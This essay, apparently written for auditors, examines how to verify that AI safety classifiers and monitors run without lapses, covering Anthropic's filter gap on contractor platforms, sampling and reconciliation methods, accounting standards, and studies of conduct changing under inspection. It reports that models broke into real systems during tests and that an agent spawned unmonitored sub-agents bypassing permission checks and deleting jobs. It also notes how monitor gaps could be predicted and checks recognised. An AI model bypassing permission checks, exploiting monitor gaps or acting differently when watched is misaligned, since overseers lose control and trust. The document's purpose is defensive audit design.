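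This kind of audit needs a log of every request the classifier reads. The sampled requests from the platforms would have been missing from that log. A log of only flagged requests doesn't help, because harmless requests don't appear in it whether or not the classifier is running.

The absence of flags from the platforms would not have stood out either. When Anthropic later searched the old conversations with another model, that model flagged 1,197 transcripts, or three to four a day out of some 400,000 daily exchanges. A route with no flags would therefore have looked much like one whose users rarely ask about dangerous biology. But several hundred of the flagged transcripts came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers out of a model. Any of these exchanges that the classifier would normally have stopped was in effect a failed check on the route where it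 was off, but apparently nobody was reading them for that purpose.

### The review of the old conversations

Anthropic had no log of flags, so it had to go back to the conversations themselves. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn from the affected period, prompting it to flag high-risk biological content. Of the 1,197 flagged transcripts, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations had potential for both legitimate and harmful use.

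Anthropic concluded that the lapse was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. The computer-security blog ai.rud.is, in its commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), traces this reasoning to the company's view that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes weeks of sustained interaction.

The review has a considerable advantage over any sampled audit because Sonnet 5 went through all the human turns. Sonnet 5 may still have failed to recognise some of what it was looking for, and the accounts give no error rate. ai.rud.is describes the material as retained transcripts, so the review would not have covered any conversations that Anthropic had already deleted.

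The treatment of the red-teaming transcripts is harder to defend. In a footnote, Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person would have been best hidden in the red-teaming transcripts, but staff read only 30 of the 378. If none of the 30 was concerning, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be, at 95 percent confidence. Reading the other 348 would not have taken long, but it might not have settled whether a threat actor was among the red-teamers, because one who wants a weapon may type the same questions as one doing the job properly.

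The argument from short conversations also has a gap, because a contractor could have spread a long project over many of them, given an average of 2,700 exchanges per person. Anthropic recognizes this problem elsewhere. According to ai.rud.is, it wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days because the steps of developing a biological weapon may each look harmless in isolation. A review that judges transcripts one at a time would miss some projects of this kind, and the accounts do not mention any attempt to link a single contractor's conversations. thezvi also doubts the argument's premise, because a single good answer could be enough for someone stuck on one particular step.

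The review is good evidence against widespread misuse, because many careless people asking for dangerous help would have produced more than 62 flags. It is weaker evidence against misuse by one patient person who knew what not to type. But such people are rare, and this one would also have had to get hired by a vendor and notice that the filter was off. Anthropic's conclusion therefore seems reasonable, though the company reached it by reviewing its own conduct. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the risk report but has not done so.

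### The corrected rating, and gaps not yet found

The lapse was still ongoing when Anthropic published its first such document, the *Risk Report* (2026), in February. Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and listed the real-time classifiers first among its protections. In August it revised the February rating to low, explaining that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic might therefore have been right about every route it considered and still have arrived at the wrong rating. Neither rating has a number attached, so it is hard to say how large the correction is.

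Anthropic added that the discovery implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is consistent with its claim that the lapse probably did no harm, because the transcript review provides evidence only about the human-feedback platforms, not about routes nobody has checked.

Finding one gap should make an auditor expect others. Suppose the auditor thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a developer keeps careful track of its routes. If it does, the chance of a hidden gap on any particular minor route is 5 percent, and if it doesn't, the chance is 50 percent. Before finding any gaps, the auditor should put the chance of one on a given minor route at 14 percent. Finding one raises the probability that the developer is not keeping careful track from 20 to 71 percent, and the chance of a gap on another minor route to 37 percent. The developer can bring that last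 figure down again by searching hard for similar faults. These inputs are invented, but a first gap raises the chance of others whenever the auditor is unsure how carefully the developer tracks its routes and gaps are more likely under poor tracking.

The same reasoning applies when someone claims to have got past a classifier. thezvi thinks there is a good chance they used a route where the classifier wasn't running, rather than finding a jailbreak.

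Other developers may have similar gaps. Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly to prompt others to look for theirs, and The Next Web notes that no rival has disclosed anything comparable about its own safeguards. This lack of disclosure is only weak evidence that rivals' coverage is complete, because Anthropic also had nothing to disclose until it found the lapse.

### A separate sample for each route

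If an auditor knows which routes exist, the simplest improvement is to sample each one separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling. This guarantees that a small route gets some checks, and it gives each route its own upper bound.

The auditor then has to decide how to divide the checks. Suppose the auditor has 3,000 checks for five routes, with the invented traffic shares below, and every check comes back clean.

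| Route | Share of traffic | Checks in proportion to traffic | Upper bound | Upper bound with 600 checks each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | 60% | 1,800 | 0.17% | 0.5% |
| Programming interface | 30% | 900 | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| Cloud partner | 9% | 270 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Internal use | 0.9% | 27 | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| Contractor platform | 0.1% | 3 | 63% | 0.5% |

If checks are allocated in proportion to traffic, the contractor platform gets three. Three checks would reveal a classifier that never runs there, but a classifier that is off half the time would have a one in eight chance of passing all three. Dividing the checks equally weakens the bound for the public app from 0.17 to 0.5 percent but improves the contractor platform's from 63 to 0.5 percent, which seems a good trade. An auditor could go further and put most of the checks where the users are least vetted or the models are most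 capable.

If five separate bounds are each calculated at 95 percent confidence, the chance that at least one of them is wrong can be as high as 23 percent. An auditor who wants all five to hold at once with 95 percent confidence can calculate each at 99 percent, which raises the 0.5 percent in the last column to about 0.8 percent.

When pooling the results, the auditor should weight each route by its traffic. Suppose the classifier is off on the contractor platform, which carries 0.1 percent of traffic, and running on every other route. If the 3,000 checks are divided equally among the routes, 600 of them fail. That is 20 percent of the checks, but the classifier has lapsed on only 0.1 percent of the traffic. The auditor should also publish the result for each route, because an overall percentage can hide a route with no filter.

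It may be useful to stratify by model and customer type as well as by route, because a classifier may run for one model but not another on the same platform, or for ordinary customers but not those with special status. Five routes, four models and two kinds of customer make 40 combinations. A bound of 5 percent on each takes 59 clean checks per combination, or 2,360 in all, which is manageable if a program sends them.

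Stratification still depends on the list of routes. An auditor who had taken that list from Anthropic's February assessment would have had no stratum for the human-feedback platforms, and so would have sent no checks there.

### Counting the requests answered and the requests read

To find a route that isn't on the list, the auditor can start from the other end. Every request that gets an answer has to reach the servers that run the model, whichever way it came. The auditor can therefore compare the number of requests the servers answered with the number the classifier read. Accountants call this kind of comparison a reconciliation. Let S be the number answered in a day, C the number that the classifier read, and E the number answered without it under an approved exemption. The unexplained remainder is

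U = S − C − E.

If the classifier ran on everything it was meant to cover, U is zero.

Comparing daily totals may not be precise enough to reveal unchecked traffic. If the servers answered 400 million requests, and 400,000 of them came from a contractor platform without a classifier, the shortfall would be 0.1 percent. The two totals might usually differ by 0.2 percent for ordinary reasons, because software resends requests after a failure, users close the page before an answer arrives, and a classifier may read a long answer in several pieces. Nobody would then investigate the shortfall. It is better to give each request an identifier and match the two lists entry by entry. Grouping the results by route would then show that the classifier had read none of the contractor platform's 400,000 requests.

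Reconciliation covers all the traffic, so it has no sampling error. It can also reveal routes that nobody authorised. The contractors who obtained an API key used a path that would not have appeared on any list of products, but the servers still had to answer their requests. Reconciliation doesn't show whether the classifier judged a request correctly or whether its verdict stopped the answer, so auditors still need test requests. The two counts have to come from separate systems so that one setting can't switch off both.

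Auditors need to check exemptions with particular care. The traffic from the human-feedback platforms carried a setting for internal use, so a hasty auditor might have counted it under E. U would then have been zero, and the reconciliation would have balanced exactly. In February, Anthropic listed manual vetting of exempt users among its protections, but it had not vetted the contractors or decided to exempt them, even though they were exempt in practice.

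An auditor should therefore sample E at random as its own stratum and ask who sent each sampled request and who approved its exemption. If contractors sent only 5 percent of the exempt requests, 59 random draws would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of theirs. Comparing the accounts under the internal-use setting with the company's staff list might have been even quicker, since 50,000 of those accounts belonged to people who did not work there.

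### Internal use

Developers also use their own models heavily. Their staff run AI agents that write code and operate computing clusters, often without the safeguards that customers get. Public claims about classifiers mostly cover released products, so an audit of those claims can leave this traffic out. But if the worry is that an agent might do damage inside the company, the audit needs to sample internal use.

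For this purpose, Anthropic relies mainly on automated monitors that read records of its staff's AI use after the fact. According to ai.rud.is, coverage in the August report varied greatly by type of traffic. One monitor read all the extended reasoning that models produced through the most common agent tools, but the monitors read only a small fraction of one percent of some other traffic. Anthropic acknowledged that the monitors did not cover all agentic use, and that a sufficiently perceptive AI system could in principle predict some of the gaps. Anthropic left its description of specific weaknesses out of the public version.

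Partial coverage of this kind can be adequate for estimating how common a behaviour is but poor at catching a single event. Suppose a monitor reads a random one in 500 of a million requests. If it finds no behaviour it would recognise in those 2,000, that is enough to rule out, at 95 percent confidence, that more than 0.15 percent of all the requests contain it. But if one request in the million does serious damage, the monitor has only a one in 500 chance of reading it. If some traffic is excluded from sampling, the monitor can't estimate even how common the behaviour is there.

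Staff may also never hear about a dangerous action that the monitors have checked. A second stage removes false alarms before staff review about 50 of the most concerning records a week. It cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi reports that in two of the test cases it also removed most of the true alarms. If a monitor samples one request in 500 and passes on half the real problems in that sample, it passes on about one real problem in 1,000.

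Evaluations were another large omission. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The models were intentionally run without safeguards against hacking, but a misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic began the investigation that found these incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed a breach of its own. Anthropic's monitoring had concentrated on internal coding agents, and it wrote in August that "what this work missed was evaluations". It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If three bad runs are hidden among 100,000, a random sample of 1 percent has about a 3 percent chance of including any of them.

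The August report also describes an incident on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task there. Because of some old instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored. Anthropic learned that these agents existed because one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of such clusters.

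## Reasoning from a mechanism that has not changed

Random checks work even if the auditor knows nothing about how a safeguard operates. Financial and security auditors usually understand the controls they test, and they use this knowledge to draw conclusions about a whole year from far fewer tests than the rule of three would require. For an automated control, they may run only one. This reasoning is sound under certain conditions, but a blocking classifier meets only some of them.

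### Reports on a date and reports on a period

Companies that handle other firms' data often show their customers a SOC 2 report, a format defined by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. An outside accountant examines the company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters such as availability and privacy. A Type 1 report gives the accountant's opinion on whether suitable controls were in place on a particular date. A Type 2 report covers a period, often six or twelve months, and adds the accountant's tests, their results and an opinion on whether the controls worked as designed over that period (their "operating effectiveness").

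A Type 1 report is almost no help in supporting a claim of continuous operation. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American listed companies. Similarly, under *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, a report on an outside service provider that omits tests of operation "does not provide evidence of operating effectiveness".

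The auditor's own opinion under AS 2201 also concerns a single date, usually the end of the financial year. The auditor needs evidence that the controls worked for long enough before that date, but this period may be shorter than the full year. If managers replace a faulty control in time, the auditor can test the new one and ignore the old one when forming this opinion. A classifier that was off from January to September and running properly from October could therefore pass an audit of this kind in December. Anyone commissioning an audit of a claim of continuous operation should ask for an opinion on the whole period.

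### How many tests auditors run

AS 2201 ranks tests of a control by the strength of the evidence they usually provide. From weakest to strongest, the tests are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. For a blocking classifier, re-performance could mean sending a request that it should block. Asking staff is never enough on its own to conclude that a control works. Auditors are also not allowed to infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts. Similarly, a developer that has found no misuse has not shown that its classifier was on.

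When auditors test a sample, they first set a tolerable deviation rate, the highest failure rate they can accept without relying less on the control. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, suggests 5 percent or less if the auditor relies heavily on the control and has little other evidence, and 10 percent or more if other tests support the conclusion. In its example, an auditor who finds no failures in 60 items can accept a control at a tolerable rate of 5 percent. This agrees with the earlier calculation, because a control that fails 5 percent of the time has a 4.6 percent chance of passing 60 random tests. If two of the 60 items fail, the auditor may decide that the risk is too high, because a control that fails 5 percent of the time would produce two or fewer failures 42 percent of the time.

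When auditors cannot test an item, they should ordinarily count it as a failure. An auditor of a classifier should likewise count a sampled request as a failure if its records are missing.

Neither standard sets sample sizes according to how often a control operates, but auditing firms have their own conventions, which vary. The table below gives typical numbers of tests. Its last column gives the largest number of failures that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, when a random sample finds none.

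| How often the control operates | Typical number of tests | Failures still plausible after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Monthly | 2 | 8 of 12 |
| Weekly | 5 | 22 of 52 |
| Daily | 25 | 39 of 365 |
| Many times a day | 25 to 60 | 11% to 5% |
| Automated | 1 | Almost any number, from the test alone |

Two clean tests of a monthly control are weak evidence by themselves. Auditors accept so few tests because they also know who performs the control, have seen how it works, and look for errors in the accounts directly. The same approach applies to security reports. For SOC 2 examinations, the accounting firm Linford & Co lists the sampling method, the sample size and the tolerable deviation rate as the main considerations.

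A tolerable rate of 5 percent would let a classifier be off for 18 days a year. Accountants can defend that rate because a missed control often does no harm. A payment that lacks a signature may still be proper. Most requests that get past a classifier are harmless too, but unlike an accounting error, giving someone instructions for a biological weapon can't be corrected later. AS 2201 also states that a control doesn't have to operate without any deviation to count as effective. An auditor's report that a control operated effectively throughout a year is therefore closer to a claim about the percentage of the time it worked than to a claim that it was never off.

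### One test of an automated control

Suppose a program blocks payment of any invoice that doesn't match an order and a delivery record. If it handles one unmatched invoice correctly, it should handle the next 5,000 the same way, because it isn't subject to fatigue or favouritism. AS 2201 allows auditors to use this reasoning in later years' audits, a strategy it calls benchmarking. The auditor tests the automated control once to establish a baseline. In a later year, after verifying that the control has not changed, the auditor may conclude that it still works and not repeat the test. The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must also be effective, and the auditor has to keep testing those.

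The standard does not specify how long a baseline lasts. Protiviti, a consultancy, considers three years a generally appropriate interval, with a new baseline after any significant configuration change. Auditors commonly use the same reasoning within a single year to justify testing an automated control once instead of 25 or 60 times.

The argument has four premises:

1. The control worked when the auditor tested it.
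2. Software behaves the same until someone changes it.
3. Every change passes through a controlled process, in which staff review, test and approve it.
4. The change log, the record of every alteration to the system's code and settings, is complete.

If all four premises are true and the log contains no change that could have stopped the control, the control worked throughout. This conclusion is stronger than any that sampling can support, because it rules out even a one-minute lapse. But it depends on every premise, so an auditor with a 2 percent doubt about each could have as much as an 8 percent doubt about the conclusion. If one premise is false, the single test is not enough to show that the control worked throughout.

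The PCAOB's recent amendments (Federal Register, 2024) put more emphasis on controls over information technology, including the general controls that the argument depends on. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Rules for Auditors on Technology-Aided Analysis*, auditors who test a company's controls over electronic information should, where applicable, include its general technology controls and automated controls. An amendment to the sampling standard that takes effect on 15 December 2026 affects only a paragraph on risks other than sampling, so the example of 60 items does not change.

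### Does a clean test carry over to other requests?

The invoice program follows a written rule. An auditor can read the rule, try one case for each of its branches, and know how the program will treat every invoice. A blocking classifier has learned from examples, and nobody can read its rule in the same way. If it blocks a question about growing a pathogen, it might still allow the same question in another language. An auditor therefore needs a large and varied set of test requests to establish how well it works.

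Establishing that the classifier is running takes much less. If it stops one request, it is probably also checking other requests that take the same path through the developer's systems. But settings can send traffic down different paths depending on the customer, region, model or type of use. A test from an ordinary account would not have shown whether the classifier was running on traffic from Anthropic's contractors, which carried a setting meant for internal use. The auditor therefore needs a baseline test for each combination of settings that could change a request's path.

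### Can an unchanged classifier stop working?

A deployed classifier does not normally learn from the requests it processes. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed until the developer installs new ones. As with any other program, it seems fairly safe to assume that the classifier will behave the same way until someone changes it, as long as the conditions in which it runs also stay the same.

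A safeguard whose code has not changed can still fail when it is overloaded. The gateway that passes requests to the classifier usually waits only a limited time for an answer. Suppose it waits one second and then lets the request through unchecked. At night every answer arrives in time, so a single test then would find no problem. In the busiest hour, 3 percent of answers arrive too late. If there are 20 million requests in that hour, 600,000 go unchecked. If the gateway instead refuses requests when the limit expires, users get error messages, but no request gets an unfiltered answer. Unchanged software can also stop working on a particular date, for instance when the security certificate that lets the gateway connect to the classifier expires.

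Inputs can change while the code stays the same. AS 2201 gives the example of a control that assumes a file contains only positive amounts and stops being effective once negative amounts appear. Similarly, users of an AI system may switch to languages or kinds of request that were rare in the classifier's training data, so that the classifier misses more of what it should block. This is a weakness rather than a lapse, because the classifier is still running but works less well. If a product starts to accept images but its classifier reads only text, the classifier runs on every request without reading all of it. Whether that is a lapse depends on what the developer claimed to cover, so the claim should specify which parts of a request the classifier reads.

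### Would the change log show what changed?

Developers can alter a blocking classifier without touching its code. They can retrain it and install new weights, raise the threshold (the score above which it blocks a request) so that it blocks less, or reroute some traffic through a different gateway. They can also use a feature flag, a switch that turns part of a system on or off for some users without a new release. Flags take effect within seconds, which is why engineers value them and why a company may let one person change a flag without review. Each kind of change may have its own log, and a log of code changes might contain none of them.

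AS 2201 addresses part of this problem by noting that an automated control may depend on related files, tables, data and parameters, such as the table of rates a program uses to calculate interest. For a blocking classifier, the control includes the weights, thresholds, routing rules and flags, and the auditor has to verify that none of them has changed.

Auditors usually check the change process itself by sampling, which brings back the uncertainty that the one-test argument was supposed to avoid. Suppose a developer made 400 changes in a year, and the auditor picks 25 at random and finds that staff properly reviewed and approved each of them. At 95 percent confidence, as many as 43 of the 400 could still have lacked proper review or approval, and any one of those could have disconnected the classifier.

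A sample drawn from the change log also cannot reveal changes that were never logged, even if the log is tamper-evident, because tamper evidence protects only existing entries. AS 2315 describes the same difficulty with unrecorded purchases, which an auditor can't find by sampling the recorded ones. The auditor can instead look at later payments and check whether the company recorded a purchase for each. For a classifier, the auditor can similarly start from the running system. A program can fingerprint the installed weights and settings every few minutes, and the auditor can look for an approval for each change in the fingerprint.

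The claim that the classifier covers every product can become false even if the classifier hasn't changed. If another team launches a product that never sends its traffic to the classifier, all four premises can still be true of the classifier. The one-test argument applies only to traffic that reaches the control. To find traffic that doesn't, auditors need to reconcile the requests answered with the requests the classifier read.

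### Restoring the argument

Most of these problems are common to all online software. What a learned system weakens most is the premise that the control worked when tested, because a few test requests reveal less about how it treats the rest. Learning also makes drift harder to notice, since nobody wrote down the assumptions that the new inputs violate. The other problems come from settings and operations. The evidence an auditor would want depends on the problem:

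| Problem | Evidence that would restore the argument |
|---|---|
| Retraining | A version number attached to every verdict, and a full set of test requests for each new version |
| Changed threshold | A record of every value with its dates, and test requests that score just above the approved threshold |
| Changed routing | A test on every path after each change, and matching counts of requests answered and read |
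| Feature flags | A log that the flag system writes automatically, and a second person's approval for any flag that can bypass the classifier |
| Overload | A trial under heavy load, and a count of requests that passed the time limit |
| Drifting inputs | Regular human review of recent requests, including ones the classifier allowed |

Even with this evidence, benchmarking in the accountants' sense is poorly suited to AI classifiers. AS 2201 describes it as better suited to stable applications with few changes, and developers revise their classifiers often. An auditor can instead start a new baseline at each change. If a developer makes 40 relevant changes in a year and has five routes, the auditor would test 41 versions on each route, or 205 tests in all. By comparison, showing by random checks alone that the classifier was on at least 99.9 percent of the time would take 2,995 clean checks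 per route, or nearly 15,000 in all.

The developer can run these tests automatically. An article from AICPA & CIMA, which represents accountants, quotes a practitioner who argues that auditors need to adapt to clients that automate their control tests. The auditor then also has to examine the testing program, since it may contain faults.

Adding some checks at random moments would still be worthwhile. If 59 of them on each route come back clean, the auditor can bound the lapsed share at 5 percent, provided the checks can detect the lapse. This bound holds even if the change log is incomplete or the classifier fails in a way nobody had considered.

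### PwC's reports on Facebook

A well-known dispute over a period report concerns Facebook's privacy controls. In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had misled users about their privacy. The FTC's order, dated 27 July 2012, required the company to run a comprehensive privacy program and have an outside assessor report on it every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) as the assessor.

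PwC's (2017) report, dated 12 April, covered the two years from 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017. PwC concluded that the company's controls worked with "sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected the privacy of the information the order covered, and that they had "so operated throughout the Reporting Period, in all material respects".

A year later the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had bought data on millions of Facebook users from the developer of a personality-quiz app. According to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018), the app gathered the data in 2014 and Facebook discovered the sale in late 2015. Critics concentrated on the 2017 report, but only the discovery fell within its period. The collection fell within the period of the previous report, in which PwC (2015)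 examined management's assertion that the controls had operated with sufficient effectiveness over the two years to 11 February 2015.

Many readers took the 2017 report to be a finding about everything that had happened to users' data. AP's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) reported that the audit "found no problems" although Facebook knew of the affair at the time. The technology site KitGuru wrote that PwC believed Facebook was compliant with all its responsibilities, but PwC had stated that it did not evaluate whether Facebook complied with privacy laws and regulations. Facebook itself omitted the opinion's reference to reasonable assurance when it wrote to the FTC in July 2017 that PwC had found the controls "effective to protect the privacy of Facebook's covered information".

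PwC had the narrower task of examining an assertion by Facebook's management, using criteria specific to the company. PwC lists inquiry, observation and inspection as its procedures. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) explained that its program rested on nine assertions supported by 61 controls. The FTC had asked how far the assessment covered companies Facebook had bought. PwC replied that it had left out affiliates that operated independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. In 2017, the FTC again asked for clarification about acquired companies.

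PwC has a reasonable defence. An opinion that controls give reasonable assurance does not guarantee that nothing went wrong, and an app developer can break Facebook's terms even when Facebook's own controls work as designed. The data had also left Facebook before the 2017 reporting period began, so the controls could have worked in 2015 and 2016 as PwC described.

This defence is weaker for the earlier report, and it leaves out what Facebook knew by late 2015. The discovery of the sale was direct evidence of how well Facebook could control outside developers' use of data, and an assessor would have wanted to examine it. The Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018) reported that it was unclear from the published version, more than half of which was fully redacted, whether Facebook had told PwC. An assessment built around management's assertions had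 little chance of uncovering the sale if Facebook hadn't disclosed it, and if Facebook had, readers of the public version could not see how PwC weighed the information.

In July 2019 the US government filed a complaint on the FTC's behalf. According to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order*, the complaint alleged, among other things, that Facebook had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy program, the subject of PwC's opinions. Under the modified order of April 2020, an assessor could no longer rely primarily on management's assertions. Protiviti, which carried out the first assessment under that order, reported that it had followed this rule, and it included the gaps and weaknesses it found. An auditor of AI safeguards could adopt the same rule by testing the classifier directly instead of starting from the developer's statement that it was on.

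Readers could misunderstand a report on an AI filter in much the same way. In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examines whether the controls behind Meta's published figures on content enforcement operated effectively and whether Meta calculated the figures accurately. An accurate count of removed posts doesn't measure how many harmful ones stayed up, so a favourable opinion doesn't mean that Meta removed the content it should have, though readers could easily take it that way. Ernst & Young also notes that Meta sometimes changes how it defines and measures enforcement, so even accurate figures from two different years may not be comparable.

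### The allegations against Delve

All of these reports depend on somebody having run the tests they describe. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (March 2026) accused the start-up of that name, which sells software for obtaining security certifications, of faking evidence and writing conclusions for auditors, who then approved them. Corporate Compliance Insights describes DeepDelver as a group of anonymous former customers working from a leaked spreadsheet. The group claimed that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors.

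Delve denied fabricating reports. According to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026), a Delve employee then gave DeepDelver internal screenshots and videos. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats the claims as unproven and warns that companies may face legal liability if they relied on flawed certifications.

Similar wording is not strong evidence of fraud, because customers of the same software often have the same controls and use a template to describe them. Conclusions written before the tests were run would be much more serious. A regulator who receives a period report on a blocking classifier can guard against this by asking for the time and content of each test request and looking up a few of the requests in the developer's traffic records.

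## How conduct changes when inspectors are present

Every bound so far assumes that a safeguard is in the same state whether or not anybody is checking it. Researchers who compared conduct during and between inspections of air quality, nursing homes and hospitals found that this assumption often fails. The inspected party may know the date of a check, notice the inspectors arriving, or recognise the check itself. Staff may also work harder while somebody is watching.

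A recognisable check is one that the inspected party or its system can tell apart from ordinary activity. Suppose a developer recognises nine checks in ten and makes sure the classifier is on for those. Only one check in ten can then find a lapse, so 2,995 clean checks support an upper bound of 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If the developer recognises every check, the checks give no bound. An auditor seldom knows how many checks the developer recognises, so it helps to look at places where someone has measured conduct with and without an inspector.

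### Dirtier air on unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in outdoor air. Many monitoring sites collect these particles on filters, which technicians have to fetch and weigh, so the EPA let a large share of sites measure on only one day in six. It published the dates a year ahead.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to measure air pollution on the five days in every six when monitors were not running. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight the particles in the air scatter and absorb, in squares ten kilometres wide. In the air around 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, there were on average 1.6 percent more particles on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

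The EPA's calendar is the same across the country, so Zou could look for the six-day pattern in places where nobody had a reason to follow it. There was no gap near sites that measured every day, or near sites that used the calendar to measure pollutants without a legal limit. The gap closed where the EPA's partners retired a monitor that ran one day in six. An innocent explanation is hard to think of, because neither the weather nor ordinary business runs on a six-day cycle.

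After a pollution monitor was retired, pollution rose on the days it used to operate and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on monitored days rather than moving them to the next day. The unmonitored days are therefore the better guide to normal conditions.

The gap averaged 1.6 percent but was largest in counties at risk of breaching the annual standard, which was then 15 micrograms per cubic metre. It exceeded 7 percent when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms, and vanished when the level had been far below. Suppose an area has 15.5 micrograms on unmonitored days and the gap is 7 percent throughout. The monitor would record 14.5, which is within the limit, while the true average would be 15.3.

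The penalties for dirty air fall on whole counties, and factories don't usually have last month's readings, so Zou suspects that local governments coordinate some of the cuts. Cities and states were 10 percent more likely to issue a public warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. But this difference accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, too few to explain much of the gap.

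The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) compares days with monitors on and off at 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020. Estimated particle levels were about 9 percent higher on off-days near sites that measure one day in three, and about 4 percent higher near sites that should measure daily but sometimes miss a day. Results were inconclusive for sites that measure one day in six. When the office analyzed 423 intermittent sites individually, it found significantly worse air on off-days at 151 and significantly better air at 17.

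These results don't fit well with Zou's, which showed no significant gap overall at one-in-three sites. The two studies cover different years, but the inspector general's method is also weaker, so Zou's study is the better evidence that conduct changes with the monitoring schedule. The inspector general's main analysis used a single explanatory variable, whether the monitor was on, and did not exclude wildfires. The estimated particle levels also came from a model based partly on monitor readings, so they might differ between on-days and off-days for technical reasons. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but did not share them with the inspector general. The inspector general did not claim to have shown malicious behaviour at any particular site.

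In December 2024, the EPA agreed to stop posting the calendar on its public website. State and local agencies still receive it because they run the monitors. The change hides the dates from factories, but the governments that face the penalties still have them, and if Zou is right, those governments coordinate the cuts.

An inspected party that sees results as they come in can also adjust its conduct without knowing the inspection schedule. The EPA Office of Inspector General describes a company in Texas that received readings from a nearby state monitor every five minutes. According to press allegations, the company used them to adjust its emissions so that the monitor would record less pollution. Oklahoma had given another of the company's plants the same kind of access, and withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation. An auditor of an AI safeguard should be careful about letting the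 developer see the results of checks while the audit is still running.

### Extra nurses while inspectors are in the building

US law requires nursing home inspections to be unannounced. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) used daily payroll records from more than 15,000 homes for 2017 to 2019 to test whether staffing still changed around inspections. It compared each home's staffing at those times with its usual level, adjusting for year, month and day of the week.

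Staffing peaked on the day before the inspection's last day. That day, a home's nurses together worked 10.2 more hours than usual, an increase of 8.0 percent, and its nurse assistants worked 6.6 more, or 3.4 percent. The increase was gone the day after the inspection ended, when nurse hours were slightly below normal. The homes did not submit these payroll records until after the quarter had ended, and inspectors could see who was there, so inventing hours would not have influenced them.

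The homes also had fewer patients to look after. Admissions fell by 9 percent at the peak, and temporary discharges rose by 4.3 percent. Nearly all the extra discharges were of patients who went to a hospital and returned to the same home within two weeks. Some of the drop in admissions may not have been deliberate, because a home that is busy with inspectors has less time to admit people.

It is unclear whether homes knew the date or only reacted once inspectors arrived. The average gap between inspections was 390 days, so a home that had gone 14 months without one could guess that a visit was near. Temporary discharges and vaccinations peaked earlier than staffing did, so homes may have prepared. But inspectors reliably record only the end date of a visit, so Chen and Dillender could not tell whether staffing rose before the visit began.

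Nursing homes can add staff without knowing about an inspection in advance, because it lasts several days and a manager can ask nurses to work an extra shift. Nearly all the extra nursing hours came from the homes' own employees rather than agency staff. Total staff hours rose more at homes with more to gain (for-profit homes, those with poor earlier ratings, and those in competitive areas) and at homes with more registered nurses living nearby.

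An 8 percent increase in nurse hours is a little over one eight-hour shift a day, so the staffing inspectors see is not completely different from normal. The choice of inspection days can mislead them more. Nurse hours fall at weekends by nearly four times as much as they rise for an inspection, so an inspector who came only on weekdays would overestimate a home's usual staffing even if the home changed nothing for the visit.

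Payroll records also show much worse staffing on ordinary days than the older data did. Medicare officials calculate an expected staffing level for each nursing home from its residents' needs, as a benchmark for public ratings rather than a legal minimum. *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (Geng, Grabowski and Stevenson, 2019) compared these levels with a year of payroll records. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where Stevenson works, 54 percent of homes reached their expected level less than 20 percent of the time. For registered nurses alone, 91 percent of homes reached it less than 60 percent of the time. In the McKnight's article *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, Grabowski says that three-quarters of homes almost never reached the registered-nurse level.

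Before these records existed, the government relied on staffing figures that homes reported themselves for a short period around the annual inspection. Those figures were higher than the ones in the records. Grabowski says this was because the homes supplied the numbers with little auditing and because staffing really was higher around inspections. The two effects are hard to separate afterwards.

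### Lower mortality in inspection weeks

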